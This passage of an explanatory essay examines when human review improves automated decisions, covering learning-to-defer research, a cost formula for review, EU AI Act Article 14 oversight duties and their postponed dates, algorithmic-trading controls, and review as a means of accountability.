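| Case | Model's chance of being right | Person's chance of being right | With a 70% confidence threshold | With learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | Person | Person |
| B | 60% | 55% | Person | Model |
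| C | 80% | 95% | Model | Person |

The threshold sends case B to the person, who would do worse on it than the model, and leaves case C with the model, although the person would do much better on it.

Suppose every mistake costs the same in the value-of-review formula. Let p be the chance that the model is wrong, d the chance that the reviewer fixes a wrong decision, and f the chance that the reviewer overturns a correct one. The decision after review is right with probability p × d + (1 − p) × (1 − f). The model alone is right with probability 1 − p, so the gain from review, before its cost, is p × d − (1 − p) × f.

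Researchers train such a system on past cases that record the correct answer and what each expert said. It is hard to train a neural network to minimize the number of mistakes directly, because that number changes in jumps, so they minimize a smoother substitute. They call the substitute consistent if, with enough data, minimizing it leads to the best possible choice of who decides. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists consistent methods for one expert, published in 2020, and for several experts, published from 2022 onward. It also describes a 2025 method by DeSalvo and colleagues that makes training cheaper by asking only some of the experts about each example.

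More recent work tries to adapt these methods to real workplaces, where reviewers come and go. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested a system that learns as it goes, using images that people had labeled. The researchers used the labels to simulate three experts, each good at recognizing only some kinds of object. They compared their method with a simpler rule that used the model when its confidence was at least 50% and otherwise picked an available expert at random. The experts their method chose were substantially more accurate on the images they received than those the simpler rule chose. The test favored their method because the researchers had given the experts different strengths, which the simpler rule ignored.

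Other research considers limits on the human reviewers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) studies experts whose skill changes, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies language models that pass cases to experts who may already be overloaded.

These methods may fail when conditions change abruptly. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) states that its analysis assumes fixed conditions and experts who behave as they did in training. If conditions change, an algorithm that learned from last year's cases where the model tends to fail may be wrong about where it fails this year. The algorithm also cannot account for a rumor that a reviewer heard this morning. Reviewers therefore need a way to pick up cases that the algorithm did not send them, and the firm still needs to audit a random sample of the rest.

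Reviewers could also lose skill if they see only the cases that suit them. Under Kahneman and Klein's second condition, they need regular practice with feedback, and a reviewer who sees only strange cases may forget what a normal one looks like. A firm could mix in some ordinary cases and also use them to measure d and f.

### What current rules require

The European Union's AI Act is the main general law on human oversight of AI. Its Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, which include tools that score exams, sort job applications or help decide who gets a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview.

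According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, spot malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Oversight measures should match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

Article 14 requires people to check every decision only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The organization may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate. Article 14 also sets no standard for how often reviewers' overrides should be right, so reviewers could make decisions worse even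 if the provider built a clear screen and a working stop button.

These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| High-risk systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | August 2, 2028 |

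Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their designs change significantly afterward. Providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the designs don't change.

The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include trading shares, but firms that trade by algorithm already face detailed rules. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) combines several kinds of review:

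| When | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Before launch or a major update | Test the algorithm and have a person chosen by senior management authorize it |
| Before launch | Set limits on prices, on the number and value of orders, on positions, and on how many instruments and trading venues the algorithm uses |
| While trading | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |
| Every year | Validate its systems, and test them with twice the highest volume of the past six months |

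A regulation reproduced in the handbook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires the trader in charge of an algorithm to monitor its activity in real time.

These rules require people to oversee the installation of new code and the use of the off switch, oversight that Knight Capital lacked, but they don't require a person to approve each order. The off switch cancels only unfilled orders, so a firm in Knight's position would still own billions of dollars of unwanted shares and would have to decide how to sell them.

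In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, published a briefing on how to supervise algorithmic trading (Central Bank of Ireland, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, 2026). ESMA notes that the briefing is not binding and includes some considerations on the use of AI. ESMA considers trading algorithmic even when a person intervenes, as long as a computer sets any individual feature of the order other than where to send it (JD Supra, *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*). A firm therefore cannot avoid the controls on algorithmic trading by having someone approve orders whose price or size an algorithm chose.

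In November 2026, the FCA warned banks to strengthen their controls after failures led to undetected gaps in monitoring and to unintended trading positions (Jakubowski, 2026, *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks*). The Bank of England is exploring "kill switches" for AI trading (Computer Weekly, 2026, *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns*).

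### Review as accountability

The value-of-review formula counts only whether review makes decisions better or worse, but many people would say review has another purpose. Someone refused a loan may want a person to explain the refusal, listen to new facts and answer for any mistake. If that is worth A dollars per decision, A should be added to the formula as a benefit, and the routine review becomes worthwhile once A is more than $14.60. Few people would pay that much for a human check on a $20 refund, but most would pay far more for one on a decision to remove a child from a home, even if the model were usually right.

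But an organization can sometimes provide accountability without having a person check each case, by giving people a right to appeal. Appeals also direct reviewers to the likely mistakes. Suppose the model in the routine case wrongly refuses 2% of applicants. If 60% of them appeal, along with 5% of the applicants it treated correctly, about 20% of the appeals will involve a mistake. With the other numbers unchanged, each review of an appeal is worth almost $80. This works only if people know about the decision and can contest it, and those with the least time or confidence may not appeal.

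An organization can also hold a named person responsible for the whole system, as the trading rules do by requiring someone to authorize each algorithm. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, have suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop.

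Human review can blur responsibility. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* lists unclear accountability among the risks when a model and a person share a decision. A clerk who has 30 seconds per case, sees only the model's score and must justify every disagreement to a manager has little power to change the outcome. If the decision turns out badly, the organization can blame the clerk, who can blame the model.

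People may also trust a decision more because a person took part, even if that person did not improve it. The added trust helped the European bank's customers because the advice was good, but it would have hurt them if the advice had been bad. An organization that relies on human review to reassure people should therefore publish how often its reviewers override the model and how often those overrides prove right.
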